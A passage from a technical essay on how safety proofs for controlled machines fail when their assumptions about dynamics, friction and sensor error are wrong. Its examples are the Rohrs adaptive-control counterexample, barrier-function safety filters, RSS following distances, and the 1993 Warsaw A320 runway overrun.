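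They demonstrated the consequences on a simple plant, modeled as one lag with the transfer function 2/(s + 1), so the model's output settles at twice the command with a time constant of one second. The simulated "real" plant also contained the factor 229/(s² + 30s + 229), which adds two lags about fifteen times faster. An engineer might reasonably leave this factor out because slow signals pass through it almost unchanged.

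The controller adjusted two gains, k_r on the target signal and k_y on the measured output, to make the plant behave like a reference model, 3/(s + 3). For the plant without the additional lags, the ideal gains are 1.5 and −1. The simulations started at 1.14 and −0.65. With the gains held fixed, the real plant, which includes the lags, would have stayed stable for any k_y between its starting value and about −17, so the starting gains were not close to causing instability.

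| Target signal | Disturbance on the output | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 + 1.85 sin 16.1t | none | unstable |
| 0.3 + 2.0 sin 8t | none | no instability seen |
| 2.0 | 0.5 sin 16.1t | unstable |
| 2.0 | 0.5 sin 8t | k_y drifts until the loop is unstable |
| 0 | 3.0, constant | k_y drifts until the loop is unstable |

Rohrs and colleagues identified two mechanisms. The output of a plant with one lag can never fall more than a quarter of a cycle behind its input, but at 16.1 radians per second the real plant's output is half a cycle behind. The controller's correction then has the wrong sign and increases the error, while the adaptation keeps making the correction stronger. At 8 radians per second the lag is smaller, which is why the second simulation in the table did not become unstable.

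The drift has a different cause. The adaptation rule changes each gain at a rate proportional to the error multiplied by a measured signal. If a disturbance puts the same oscillation into both, their product generally has a non-zero average, and the gain keeps moving in one direction. In the simulations the output seemed to settle while k_y went on drifting, so an engineer who watched only the output and stopped the test early would have concluded that the controller worked. The time to failure is inversely proportional to the square of the disturbance that remains in the output, so halving that disturbance makes the failure take four times as long but doesn't prevent it.

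### The replies to Rohrs

The 1983 version concluded that the existing algorithms could not be "serious practical alternatives" to other methods. Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1985) softened this conclusion in the journal version, which has the same title. They now considered adaptive controllers acceptable where something else could guarantee stability, such as a switch to a backup controller known to be stable.

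The journal printed a commentary by Karl Johan Åström, one of the founders of the field, directly after the article. Åström accepted the simulations but disagreed about the cause. A constant target provides only enough information to determine one parameter, but the controller was adjusting two. Many pairs of gains fit such data equally well, so a small disturbance can push the gains along the line of equivalent pairs until they reach values that the omitted lags make unstable. On the principle "don't fit a model to bad data", Åström proposed either using a target that varies slowly enough and strongly enough to provide better information, or monitoring the signals and switching adaptation off when they are uninformative.

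Rohrs and colleagues agreed that informative signals help, but warned that the modelling error a controller can then tolerate may still be extremely small. The signals must also be strong enough at low frequencies to outweigh the disturbances, which designers do not choose. In practice, someone has to shake the machine to keep its estimates accurate, which could cause a collision near a wall. The two sides evidently came to agree on some points, since Rohrs, Stein and Åström (1985) later wrote *A Practical Robustness Theorem for Adaptive Control* together.

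Later researchers repaired the theorem by limiting the adaptation. In *Adaptive Control of Scalar Plants in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, Hussain, Matsutani and colleagues (2013) keep the adjustable gain within a fixed interval, a technique known as projection. They prove that all signals then remain bounded for any bounded target signal and for a class of omitted dynamics that includes those in the Rohrs example. The designer needs to know a bound on the plant's unknown parameter and choose an interval wide enough to contain a good gain but narrow enough to exclude the dangerous ones. A bounded signal may still be large, so this result doesn't show that a machine stays inside a particular safe set.

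The newest theorems have the same form. *Adaptive Control for General Nonlinear Stochastic Systems* (2026) proves stability as long as the omitted dynamics stay below a threshold, δ₀. If the model is a neural network, making it larger may bring it closer to the real plant but can also lower δ₀, so a better fit doesn't necessarily give a larger margin.

### Safety filters under omitted dynamics

Hidden delays and lost margins also affect safety filters based on barrier functions. In *Predictive Control Barrier Functions for Discrete-Time Linear Systems with Unmodeled Delays*, Paredes Salazar, Usevitch and Goel (2025) simulated a double integrator, much like the cart. Commands took effect one time step late, which the underlying controller didn't know. The filter had to keep the system's position between −8 and 8 and its speed between −0.5 and 0.5 while the system moved to position 5. Their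 filter checks the state several steps ahead, assuming the command stays constant until then. In this simulation, the system respected both limits when the filter looked further ahead than the delay. The designer needs an upper bound on the delay, but not its exact value.

A safety filter can also greatly reduce the stability margins of the controller it protects. Mousavi, Mestres and Ames (2026), in *Stability Margins of CBF-QP Safety Filters*, studied a model of the rolling and yawing of a mid-size aircraft. Its ordinary controller is an optimal one with full state measurement, a type with guaranteed margins. This controller has a phase margin of about 73 degrees and tolerates any positive scaling of its gain. They then added a filter to keep the roll rate below a limit. While the filter is correcting commands, the phase margin in its correction loop is 2.88 degrees, and the loop becomes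 unstable if the correction is more than about 1.8% too strong.

Mousavi and colleagues also prove that if the machine applies less than the full correction, it violates the barrier inequality in every state where the filter is active. If it applies more, the safe set remains forward invariant. The aircraft therefore has proofs of both safety and stability only if the applied correction is between 1 and 1.018 times the computed one. An engineer who found generous margins in the ordinary controller and then added a proven filter would have no reason to expect such a narrow range.

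Despite its low phase margin, the filtered aircraft tolerates a delay of about 1.09 seconds in the correction, because the critical frequency is very low. The weakness can also be fixed. Redesigning the ordinary controller with the filter in mind raised the upper limit on the correction from 1.018 to 16.58. These results cover only linear models with a single safety constraint, and only errors in the filter's correction.

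Their smaller, two-state example shows how much a certificate can understate such margins. The exact calculation gives a phase margin of 33.8 degrees and a tolerable delay of 1.50 seconds. A certificate based on the small-gain condition guarantees only 18.4 degrees and 0.159 seconds, about a tenth of the exact delay tolerance. Part of the gap arises because the possible phase errors lie on an arc, but the certificate allows for a whole disk around them. The example also shows that a larger phase margin doesn't guarantee a larger delay tolerance. Redesigning the controller raised the exact phase margin to 90.8 degrees but lowered the exact delay tolerance to 1.18 seconds, because the new loop reacts faster.

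Autenrieb, Spiller and colleagues (2026), in *Closed-Loop Model-Based Control Barrier Functions with Application to Robust Flight Envelope Protection*, avoid the problem with a filter that changes the target the flight controller receives rather than the controller's commands. The feedback loop therefore keeps the margins it was designed with. In simulations of a missile performing aggressive manoeuvres, this kept the angle of attack within its limits. But the filter has to predict how the aircraft and its controller respond together, so its guarantee depends on a model of the whole loop.

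## Errors in friction and braking

The cart's maximum deceleration, which its model fixes at 5 m/s², depends on the floor as much as on the cart. On level ground, tyres can slow a vehicle by at most μg, where g is the acceleration due to gravity (9.81 m/s²) and μ is the coefficient of friction between the tyres and the road. The driving simulations in *VLM-CASE* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) use a μ of 0.8 on dry asphalt, 0.4 on a wet road and 0.2 on snow. With these values, a car limited only by its tyres needs four times as much braking distance on snow as on dry asphalt.

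Engineers can measure a motor's delay once, in a workshop, but friction changes from one stretch of road to the next. A car can accurately estimate a stretch's friction from its own motion only when it is already braking, accelerating or turning hard there, and by then it may be too late to leave more room.

### A following distance with a proof

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is a set of driving rules with mathematical proofs. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), of the driver-assistance company Mobileye, introduced it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. They aim for a car that never causes a collision, since no car can guarantee that it will never be in one. On a motorway, for example, the cars around it can close in from every side. Its rules turn common-sense maxims into formulas, and the simplest maxim is not to hit someone from behind.

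For two cars driving in the same direction in one lane, the smallest safe gap is

d = v_r ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)²/(2b_r) − v_f²/(2b_f).

The subscript r marks the rear car (the follower) and f the front car (the leader). The terms are:

- v_r ρ, the distance the follower covers at its current speed v_r during its response time ρ, before it starts to brake.
- ½aρ², the additional distance if it happens to be accelerating at its maximum rate a during that time.
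- (v_r + aρ)²/(2b_r), its braking distance from the higher speed it has then reached, where b_r is the least deceleration it will apply.
- v_f²/(2b_f), the distance the leader covers while stopping from speed v_f, where b_f is the hardest it will brake. The formula subtracts this distance because the leader moves out of the way.

If the result is negative, the formula sets the gap to zero. Apart from the response time, it is the formula for the cart's stopping distance, but with a moving wall.

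The rule also requires the follower, when the gap becomes too small, to start braking at b_r or harder within the response time and to continue until the gap is safe again or the follower has stopped. Hasuo (2022) explains in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* that this is attractive because the car can check the condition from present positions and speeds, then rely on the theorem for future safety. The set of states with a large enough gap plays the same role as the cart's safe set.

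The proof assumes the worst case for everything uncertain. The leader brakes at b_f until it stops, and the follower accelerates for the whole response time. The gap is then smallest either at the start or once both cars have stopped, so only those two moments need checking.

### A follower with less grip than the formula assumes

Suppose both cars are travelling at 25 m/s (90 km/h) and the leader can brake at 1g. The follower responds in 0.5 seconds, may accelerate at 0.3g until then, and can brake at 0.6g. The four terms are 12.5, 0.4, 59.5 and 31.9 metres, which gives a proved gap of 40.5 metres.

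If the road lets the follower brake at only 0.3g, its braking distance doubles to 119 metres and the gap it needs rises to 100 metres. If it keeps a gap of 40.5 metres, it hits the stopped leader at about 18.7 m/s, having lost less than a third of its peak speed.

Much smaller errors are also dangerous. If the follower brakes at 0.55g instead of 0.6g, it needs only 5.4 metres more than it has, but it still hits the leader at about 7.7 m/s, because a braking car loses most of its speed in the last few metres. A road test could easily miss this error, because the gap includes room for the follower to accelerate during the response time. A follower that only held its speed during that time would stop with nearly 2 metres to spare, even at 0.55g.

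Designers can add a margin by setting b_r below what the brakes can deliver. Hasuo defines b_r as the hardest comfortable braking, and quotes example values of 4 m/s² for the follower and 8 m/s² for the leader. If the follower can also brake at 8 m/s², it can lose half its grip before the assumption fails. That margin would be slightly too small for the simulated wet road, where a μ of 0.4 limits braking to 3.9 m/s².

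The formula can still give a safe distance on a slippery road. If both cars in the example can brake at only 0.3g, the leader also takes longer to stop, and the follower needs just 25.7 metres, less than the 40.5 metres it keeps. The danger comes from a difference in grip between the two cars. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019) describes how this can happen on a single stretch of road. In snowy weather, the leader may brake hard on a cleared tyre track while the follower, slightly to one side, is on ice, so an average friction value for the road would not help the follower.

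They list many other reasons the follower may brake less well than expected, including overheated or wet brakes, worn tyres and spilled cargo such as slime eels. Braking is also weaker on bends, where the tyres need some of their grip to turn the car, and on descents, where gravity pulls the car forward. On a 10% downhill grade, tyres with a μ of 0.6 slow the car at only about 0.5g. If μ is 0.1, the car cannot slow down at all on that slope, so no following distance is safe.

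The leader may also decelerate faster than b_f, because its owner has fitted better brakes or tyres or because it hits a boulder. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that the proof then fails and there might be an accident. A designer could remove this assumption by setting b_f to infinity, which treats every car ahead as if it were standing still. In the example, the gap would grow from 40.5 to 72.4 metres. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reject this as too defensive for normal traffic, and propose that regulators set reasonable values, which could differ for wet roads, ice and snow. The car would still need to detect which of these surfaces it was on.

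### The collision that the formula missed

While modelling the rule, Koopman and colleagues also found a gap in the formula itself. In some cases, the two cars' positions would overlap during braking even though the distance was safe according to the formula. Intel, Mobileye's parent company, paid for the study and employed one of its three authors.

This can happen when the follower has the better brakes. Suppose the leader travels at 20 m/s and can brake at only 0.3g, while the follower approaches at 30 m/s and can brake at 1g, with the same response time and acceleration as before. The follower's total stopping distance is about 2 metres shorter than the leader's, so the formula gives a safe gap of zero. But the follower gains about 18 metres on the leader before their speeds match, so it would crash if the gap were 10 metres. The formula allows this because it compares only the positions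 where the two cars would stop, and the follower's is behind the leader's.

The original proof excludes such cases by assuming, partway through, that the follower brakes less hard than the leader (b_r < b_f), so the gap cannot be smallest in the middle of the manoeuvre. But the statement of the result omits this condition, so an engineer who copied only the formula could miss it. Hasuo lists the condition among the parameters and calls it crucial.

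Koopman and colleagues repair the formula by adding a second calculation. If the follower is still faster at the end of the response time and has better brakes, they calculate how much the gap shrinks before the two speeds are equal. The safe gap is the larger of this distance and the one from the original formula.

The omission is harmless as long as designers assume the same very high b_f for every leader, because the follower is then always assumed to have weaker brakes. It becomes dangerous when they use a more realistic value, for example because the leader is on ice.

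### Proving safety for one road condition at a time

Designers have a strong reason to use more realistic values. Koopman and colleagues calculated the safe gap for 42 combinations of braking ranges, with both cars at 25 m/s and the other numbers the same as in the first example. The gaps range from 1.4 to 727.2 metres. Twelve of them appear below, in metres.

| Leader's braking | Follower 0.05–0.1g | Follower 0.3–0.4g | Follower 0.6–1.0g | Follower over 1g |
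|---|---|---|---|---|
| up to 0.3g | 621.0 | 25.7 | 2.2 | 1.4 |
| 0.7–1.0g | 695.3 | 100.1 | 40.5 | 16.7 |
| over 1g | 727.2 | 131.9 | 72.4 | 48.6 |

Each gap covers the worst case within its ranges. A single proof for all roads would require a car to stay more than 700 metres behind the car in front, even in summer, which is too conservative for anyone to accept.

Their alternative is to divide the operational design domain (the conditions a vehicle is meant to handle) into many "micro" domains with strict bounds, such as one for dry, flat roads and another for icy hills. Engineers prove safety separately in each domain using its own worst case, which they can stage on a test track. While driving, the car estimates the conditions and switches between domains.

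The remaining uncertainty is whether the car has chosen a domain that contains the road it is on. A car that chooses the 40.5-metre cell when the road belongs to the 100.1-metre cell will have the collision described earlier. Koopman and colleagues anticipate the objection that this only moves the uncertainty, and reply that the new form is easier to work with because the choice can draw on evidence that a braking formula doesn't include. If the temperature is below freezing and it has rained recently, the car can assume scattered ice before any sensor detects it. It can also test its brakes from time to time. The reply is reasonable, but they left the mathematics of choosing a domain to future work, so the approach doesn't yet give a probability that the choice is right.

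The guarantee can also lapse while the car is switching domains. Suppose the follower is keeping 40.5 metres when it detects that it can brake at only 0.3g. The safe gap is now 100.1 metres, about 60 metres more than it has. A slower car needs less room, so if the follower slows at 1 m/s² while the leader continues at 25 m/s, it satisfies the formula again after a little over five seconds. Until then, neither domain's proof covers it. Koopman and colleagues therefore want the car to switch early, for instance before it drives onto a bridge in near-freezing weather.

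Yang and colleagues built a system that makes such a choice from a camera image. A vision-language model (an AI model that takes images and text as input) labels the road surface as dry, wet or snow. A table converts the label into a value of μ, which sets the braking limit in the RSS formula. In simulation, they compared their system with an otherwise similar controller that always assumed dry grip. On snow, when the car ahead braked hard to a stop, the fixed controller succeeded in 9 of 18 runs and their system in all 18.

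The fixed controller rarely failed by getting too close to the car ahead. In most of its failures it slid out of its lane. Tyres have one budget of grip for braking and turning together, and if a_x is the braking deceleration and a_y the sideways acceleration, they must satisfy

√(a_x² + a_y²) ≤ μg.

On a bend with a radius of 200 metres, a car at 20 m/s needs a sideways acceleration of 2 m/s². When the friction coefficient μ is 0.2, the tyres can provide at most 1.96 m/s², so the car slides even without braking. The two-car formula has no term for turning, so a correct proof that the following distance is safe would not have prevented these failures.

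The adaptive controller's safety depends on a correct label for the road surface. After further training, the vision-language model mislabelled 6 of 1,056 test images, an accuracy of 99.43%. All the images came from the same simulator as the training data, and Yang and colleagues had matched the three values of μ to that simulator. The system has no label for ice. It updates the label every two seconds, and a car at 25 m/s travels 50 metres in that time.

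### A trained safety filter on a slippery track

A safety filter trained on data from a single surface can depend on a friction value that nobody wrote down. *Neural Integral Control Barrier Functions for Agile Collision Avoidance* (Vamsi, Zinage and colleagues, 2026) tests such a filter in simulation. The car has the parameters of a small-scale racing car and drives along a cluttered track 50 metres long and 4 metres wide. A planner proposes commands by sampling many candidates and simulating the results. The filter then corrects these commands using a barrier function and a model of the car's dynamics, both learned by neural networks from data with a friction coefficient of μ = 1.0.

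To train the barrier function, they labelled a state safe only if at least one of 22 emergency manoeuvres avoided a collision when simulated with the learned dynamics. These simulations all assume the friction in the training data.

When the real friction matched the training data and the car drove at 4 m/s, the planner alone hit something or left the track on 12 of 200 layouts. With the learned filter, it did so on none. With a conventional high-order barrier function, designed for a model that wrongly assumes the tyres never slip sideways, it did so on 70, far more than with no filter. However, the learned filter's developers set up this comparison, and someone else might have tuned the conventional filter better.

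They then lowered the friction of the simulated road, without retraining anything, and ran 16 layouts at each setting.

| Real friction | Planner alone, unsafe | With filter, unsafe | Planner alone, reached goal | With filter, reached goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 3 | 0 | 10 | 13 |
| 0.70 | 7 | 1 | 6 | 11 |

The result at 0.70 has a p-value of 0.07, so if the filter made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur about 7% of the time. This is suggestive evidence from a small sample. If Vamsi and colleagues used the same paired test as for their main result, the p-value suggests that the filter prevented seven failures and that the one failure was a new one, on a layout where the planner alone had stayed safe.

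Part of the tolerance probably comes from a deliberate margin. The filter limits sideways acceleration to 0.8g, which is 80% of the grip it assumes. The tyres can still deliver 0.8g when the true friction is 0.85, but not when it is 0.70.

The filter's proof guarantees that commands never exceed the limits of the steering and motor. It doesn't guarantee that the barrier condition always holds, because the optimisation may violate it, with a penalty, when no permitted command satisfies it. This happened on 0.16% of time steps at matched friction, 1.4% at 0.85 and 1.0% at 0.70. Allowing violations ensures that the optimisation always has a solution, so it had one at every step in all these tests, including the unsafe run.

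At higher speeds, the filter can steer the car into the wall. At 6 m/s, the front tyres reach the limit of their grip and the calculated effect of steering on the distance to the wall changes sign, so the filter steers towards the wall. As in the Rohrs simulations, a correction with the wrong sign increases the error it was meant to remove. Vamsi and colleagues list the friction limit and the transfer to real hardware among their unsolved problems.

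### The Warsaw landing of 1993

On 14 September 1993, a Lufthansa Airbus A320 with 70 people on board ran off the end of a wet runway in Warsaw, hit an embankment and caught fire. One pilot and one passenger died. The assumption that failed was in an interlock (a rule that blocks an action until certain conditions hold), not in a published safety proof.

An A320 slows down on the runway in three ways. Ground spoilers, panels on top of the wings, destroy the lift so that the aircraft's weight presses on its wheels. The engines reverse their thrust, and the wheels have brakes. Spoilers or reverse thrust could cause a crash if they came on in the air, so the aircraft allowed them only when its sensors indicated that it was on the ground:

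- The spoilers required compressed shock absorbers on both main landing gears, or wheels turning faster than the equivalent of 72 knots on both sides.
- Reverse thrust required compressed shock absorbers on both sides.
- The wheel brakes, in their normal mode, required the wheels on both sides to reach 80% of a computed reference speed.

Compressing one shock absorber took a load of about 6.3 tonnes. The pilots could not override the conditions for the spoilers and reverse thrust.

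These rules assume a landed aircraft rests heavily on both main landing gears, or the runway grips its tyres well enough to spin the wheels. At Warsaw, neither was true for several seconds. A weather front was crossing the airport and other crews had reported wind shear, a sudden change of wind, so the pilots flew faster than usual. They also had a tailwind well above the permitted 10 knots, although the airport had reported a headwind. The aircraft came in at about 159 knots, 29 above its reference speed, and banked to the right against the crosswind.

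The right landing gear touched down 770 metres along the 2,800-metre runway. The left one followed 9 seconds later, at 1,525 metres. The spoilers and reverse thrust started to operate only then, and the wheel brakes started about 4 seconds after that. The aircraft left the runway at 72 knots and hit the embankment 90 metres further on.

In *Engineering Analysis of the Landing Sequence*, Leyman (1996), an aeronautical engineer with earlier connections to Airbus, reconstructed the forces on the aircraft. At 152 knots the wings were still carrying 51.5 tonnes, which left 7.3 tonnes on the wheels, but compressing both shock absorbers takes about 12.6 tonnes. Even if the aircraft had landed with its wings level, braking would have started about 4 seconds late.

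The alternative condition, wheel speed, failed because the tyres aquaplaned, riding on a film of water with too little grip on the runway to spin the wheels up. The same weather undermined both conditions, so they didn't back each other up as a designer might have expected. The wind led the pilots to land fast, which kept the weight off the wheels, and the rain flooded the runway. High speed and a light load on the wheels also make aquaplaning more likely.

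Leyman estimates that the friction available for braking was only about 0.1 throughout the landing run, and thinks the official investigation underestimated this loss of friction. The investigators had placed fully developed aquaplaning near the end of the runway, where the aircraft's recorded deceleration fell. Leyman thinks it fell because the pilots had turned the aircraft while it kept sliding straight ahead, so the instruments measured only part of an unchanged braking force.

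To compare the causes, Leyman used a model to calculate where the aircraft would have stopped if one thing had been different. Some of the model's aerodynamic values were estimates, but it predicted that the aircraft would slow to 70 knots after 2,828 metres, and the actual distance was 2,830. The aircraft needed 3,160 metres to stop in that day's conditions. It would have needed 2,745 metres, just less than the length of the runway, if braking had not been delayed, and 2,700 if its approach speed had been no more than 20 knots above the reference speed. Without aquaplaning, the wheels would have spun up and started the braking sequence sooner, and the aircraft would have stopped in about 2,350 metres.

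Any of these three changes would have kept the aircraft on the runway, so Leyman sees no point in choosing one as the cause. The official investigation attributed the accident to the crew's decisions and added that the design of the braking systems and gaps in the operating manual had affected their actions.

According to Leyman, the interlock would have worked at speeds up to 23 knots above the normal approach speed. Lufthansa's manual allowed pilots to add 20 knots in wind shear, which left a margin of 3 knots on a day when the wind was varying by about 5 knots. Airbus's manual allowed 15 knots, which left a margin of 8 knots. Leyman heard informally that Lufthansa later recommended using less than full flaps in extreme weather, which reduces the lift after touchdown, and that Airbus changed the control logic so that the wings lose part of their lift as soon as the aircraft lands.

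## Errors in measurement, from noise to biased estimates

At Warsaw the sensors worked properly, but the rule that used their readings didn't suit the conditions. Even a suitable rule can fail if the readings are wrong. The cart's controller has only an estimate of the distance to the wall, calculated from sensor readings. The barrier condition keeps the estimated state inside the safe set, which protects the real cart only if the estimate is accurate.

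Suppose the position sensor reads 0.5 metres too long. At 10 m/s the controller applies full braking when the reading is 10 metres, but the wall is 9.5 metres away, so the cart hits it at about 2.2 m/s. The estimated state stays inside the safe set the whole time. Even at impact, the reading is 0.5 metres, which is the distance the cart needs to stop from 2.2 m/s.

An emergency stop from 20 m/s would end in the same 2.2 m/s collision. An error in the speed reading has a larger effect as the cart goes faster. If the speed sensor reads 5% low, the cart hits the wall at about 3.1 m/s after braking from 10 m/s, and at about 6.2 m/s after braking from 20 m/s. A gentler controller reduces the impact speed, but the guarantee still fails. Under the barrier rule with γ = 0.5 per second, the 0.5-metre position error makes the cart touch the wall at about 0.25 m/s.

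Cosner, Singletary and colleagues (2021), in *Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, produced this failure on a real Segway, a two-wheeled vehicle that balances itself. They drove it at 1 m/s towards a line 2 metres from its origin, with a barrier-function filter meant to stop it before the line. The filter relied on a position estimate from an onboard camera. The estimated position never crossed the line, but the Segway itself crossed it after 6.7 seconds. Cosner (2025), in *Dynamic Safety Under Uncertainty*, warns that barrier-function methods assume the state is known perfectly, which can lead to "false confidence" and catastrophic failures.

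### Which errors averaging removes

The usual remedy for a noisy sensor is to average several readings. If their errors are independent, the average of N readings has a standard deviation √N times smaller than a single reading's. Averaging works for only one of the errors below. The examples use a cart moving at 10 m/s and a sensor that takes 50 readings per second.

| Error | Example | After averaging 25 readings |
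|---|---|---|
| Independent noise | standard deviation of 0.1 m | 0.02 m |
| Correlated error | the same, but each error has a correlation of 0.9 with the one before | 0.07 m |
| Constant bias | every reading is 0.5 m too long | still 0.5 m |
| Delay | readings arrive 0.05 s late, so they are 0.5 m too long | larger, because the average includes older readings |
| Dropout | no readings for 0.2 s, so the last one becomes 2 m too long | no new readings to average |

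In the correlated case, averaging 25 readings reduces the error only about as much as averaging two independent ones. Averaging also adds its own delay. Collecting 25 readings takes about half a second, and their average age is 0.24 seconds, in which time the cart travels 2.4 metres. A plain average of the positions is therefore a far worse estimate of where the cart is now than the latest noisy reading.

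A Kalman filter avoids this by using a model of the cart's motion to bring older readings up to date. It can also keep predicting the position during a dropout. But its estimate depends on the dynamics model, and that dependence is what made Doyle's controller so fragile. The filter also doesn't remove a constant bias unless the designer includes the bias in the model and some other measurement reveals it.

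Small delays can matter even with a good filter. *Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems with Input Delays* (2020) describes simulations of a Segway that had to stay within 0.5 metres of a point while a Kalman filter estimated its state. An ordinary barrier condition kept it there with 40 control updates per second. The same condition failed with 20 updates per second, or when commands took effect 30 milliseconds late. A stricter condition, which had to hold for every state the Segway might be in, kept it safe.

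### A bound on noise is an assumption

A worst-case guarantee needs a limit on the sensor's error, and a common choice is three standard deviations. If the noise is Gaussian (normally distributed), about 0.27% of readings fall outside this limit. For a sensor sampled 50 times a second, that is about 486 of the 180,000 readings it produces each hour. If the errors are also independent, the first of these comes after about seven seconds on average, so a proof that assumes the error stays within the limit typically covers only a few seconds of driving.

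Each of these 486 readings has little effect on its own, because the cart's brake can change its speed by at most 0.1 m/s between two readings. Correlated errors are more dangerous. They exceed the limit just as often on average, but in runs, so the controller may act on a wrong position for long enough to cause a collision.

A wider limit helps if the noise is Gaussian. With a limit of six standard deviations, the sensor's error would exceed it about once in 117 days of continuous use. But this figure depends on very rare errors, which engineers can hardly check in a short test. If one reading in a thousand were a glitch, perhaps from a reflection, with ten times the usual standard deviation, the overall standard deviation would rise by only about 5%. The sensor's error, however, would exceed the same limit about 99 times an hour.

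### Tightening the condition by a known error bound

If engineers do have a bound they trust, they can build it into the barrier condition. Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, showed how:

1. Find a number ε such that the true state is always within ε of the estimate.
2. Work out how fast each part of the barrier condition can change as the state changes. The parts are the rate at which h changes without any command, the effect of the command on that rate, and α(h).
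3. Require the estimated state to satisfy the condition with enough to spare to cover the largest possible change in all three.

In symbols, with x̂ for the estimated state and u for the command, the condition is

ḣ(x̂, u) − ε(L₁ + L₂|u| + L₃) ≥ −α(h(x̂)),

where L₁, L₂ and L₃ are the greatest rates of change of the three parts. Any command that satisfies this also satisfies the ordinary condition at the true state, wherever that lies within ε of the estimate.

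For the cart with an exact speed reading and a position error of up to 0.5 metres, most of this disappears. The formula for ḣ doesn't contain the position, so only α(h) is uncertain. The braking rule becomes

a ≥ u(1 − γ(ĥ − 0.5)/v),

where ĥ is the spare distance calculated from the reading and u is again the cart's maximum braking. This is the original rule with the wall moved 0.5 metres closer. A cart whose sensor reads 0.5 metres too long now comes to rest at the wall. If the sensor is accurate, the cart stops half a metre short, which is the price of the guarantee. But if the sensor reads 0.6 metres too long, an emergency stop at the new limit ends in a collision at 1 m/s.

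Only readings that are too long endanger the cart. *Functional Observers for Output-Feedback Safety with High-Order Control Barrier Functions* (Mousavi, Mestres and Ames, 2026) uses this kind of asymmetry for linear systems. Its method estimates only the quantities that appear in the barrier condition, instead of the whole state, and needs a bound on the error in only one direction.

As with uncertain dynamics, a large enough error bound can rule out every command. With measurement error, this happens because the controller can't determine whether a command would raise or lower h. Dean and colleagues derive the largest error the method tolerates in each state, from which engineers can work out how accurate their sensors have to be. Limits on the commands make the problem harder. *Output Feedback Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026) deals with these limits by defining a smaller set for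 the estimated state. If the estimate is in this set, the true state is safe, and at least one permitted command can keep it safe.

Dean and colleagues tested their filter on a simulated Segway that had to keep its pitch angle and pitch rate within limits. In one test they added a constant offset to the pitch reading. In another, they estimated the Segway's position and pitch with a model trained on 800 camera images. In both tests, the Segway left the safe set with the ordinary filter and stayed inside it with the tightened one. The tightened filter in the camera test assumed an error of at most 0.2, but the largest error during its run was 0.201, so strictly speaking the theorem did not cover that run.

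They also estimated the maximum rates of change by taking the steepest slope between neighbouring points on a grid. The theorem holds only if the value used is at least the true maximum, but this estimate can be too low because a function may be steeper between the points.

On the real Segway, Cosner and colleagues compared the camera's position estimates with motion-capture measurements and chose an error bound of 0.4 metres. With the tightened filter, both the estimated and the real position stayed on the safe side of the line. This is good evidence that the method works when the bound holds. But the bound came from a limited set of trials, and the proof does not rule out larger camera errors in poorer light or in front of a blank wall.

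### Robust barrier functions without a known bound

Nanayakkara, Ames and Tabuada (2025), in *Safety Under State Uncertainty*, designed a barrier condition that engineers can use without knowing ε. They start from the observation that a measurement error does harm only by changing the command. If the controller's commands vary continuously with the state, a small measurement error leads to a small command error, d. This can lower ḣ by at most yd, where y is the size of the effect that one unit of command has on ḣ. They therefore require

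ḣ + α(h) ≥ c₁y + c₂y²,

with two positive constants that the designer chooses. There are then two cases:

- If d is at most c₁, the first term on the right cancels the harm and the original safe set stays forward invariant.
- If d is larger, the shortfall is never more than (d − c₁)²/(4c₂). The machine may leave the safe set, but it stays inside a somewhat larger one. With α(h) = γh, h never falls below −(d − c₁)²/(4c₂γ).

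The second case is the main advantage over the measurement-robust condition, which gives no guarantee once the error exceeds its bound. Engineers no longer need an error bound to design the controller, but they still need one to calculate which case applies and how much larger the set is. If the controller's sensitivity to the state has no overall limit, the theorem also gives no guarantee beyond a second threshold.

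Larger constants make the controller more cautious, but they can also make its commands more sensitive to the estimated state, so the same measurement error produces a larger command error. Nanayakkara and colleagues recommend starting with small values and raising them gradually. They prove that any ordinary barrier function also works with their condition, as long as the commands have no limits. A real brake has limits, so its designer has to check whether the barrier function still works with the condition.

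The cart shows why the other hypotheses need checking too. Its braking rule gains the term c₁ + c₂v/u. With both constants equal to 1 and γ = 0.5, a cart at 10 m/s starts braking at a reading of 42 metres instead of 30. But if the sensor reads 0.5 metres too long, the cart still touches the wall, at about 0.2 m/s. At low speed the brake has almost no effect on h, so y is close to zero and the added protection vanishes. The theorem excludes this case because it requires ḣ + α(h) to be strictly positive wherever the command has no effect on h, and this sum is exactly zero for a cart standing at the wall.

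Nanayakkara and colleagues simulated a wheeled robot driving along a corridor, with a reference path that repeatedly led outside it. They chose measurement errors that always made the robot seem safer than it was. With an ordinary barrier function, the robot left the corridor at an error size of only 0.1. The robust version kept it inside as long as the error stayed below a threshold, which depended on the version's two constants. With both constants set to 2 and an error size of 0.1, the robot stayed near the middle of the corridor and hardly followed its reference path.

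*Safe Navigation under State Uncertainty* (Daş, Nanayakkara and colleagues, 2025) tested the idea on a tracked robot on a raised concrete platform with two obstacles. The robot estimated its position from a camera and motion sensors. Without the protective terms, it drove off the platform and tipped over after 24 seconds. With fixed constants, it stayed safe but spent 35.8 seconds away from its reference path. A version that relaxed the constants far from the boundary had been safe in simulation with a constant error bound, but it broke the safety limit on the real robot, where the uncertainty changed over time.

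Their own version chooses new constants at every control step. It samples possible states around the estimate, calculates how much the command would vary among them, and picks the constants that keep the enlarged set as small as possible. It stayed safe and was off its path for only 16.6 seconds. But it still needs an error bound, which it takes from the position estimator's 95% confidence interval. Even an ideal 95% interval misses the true value about one time in twenty. If the estimator's noise model is wrong, the interval may be too narrow, and the controller can't detect this unless engineers also test whether the estimator's errors still match the model.

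### Probabilistic guarantees for a limited time

Gaussian noise is unbounded, so a large enough error can eventually push a machine out of any bounded safe set. *Bounding Stochastic Safety* (Cosner, Culbertson and Ames, 2024) gives an extreme example. A controller chooses a position at every step, noise with a standard deviation of 1 shifts it, and the result must lie between −1 and 1. Even if the controller always chooses zero, the best position, the system fails on about 32% of steps and has a 98% chance of failing at least once in ten steps.

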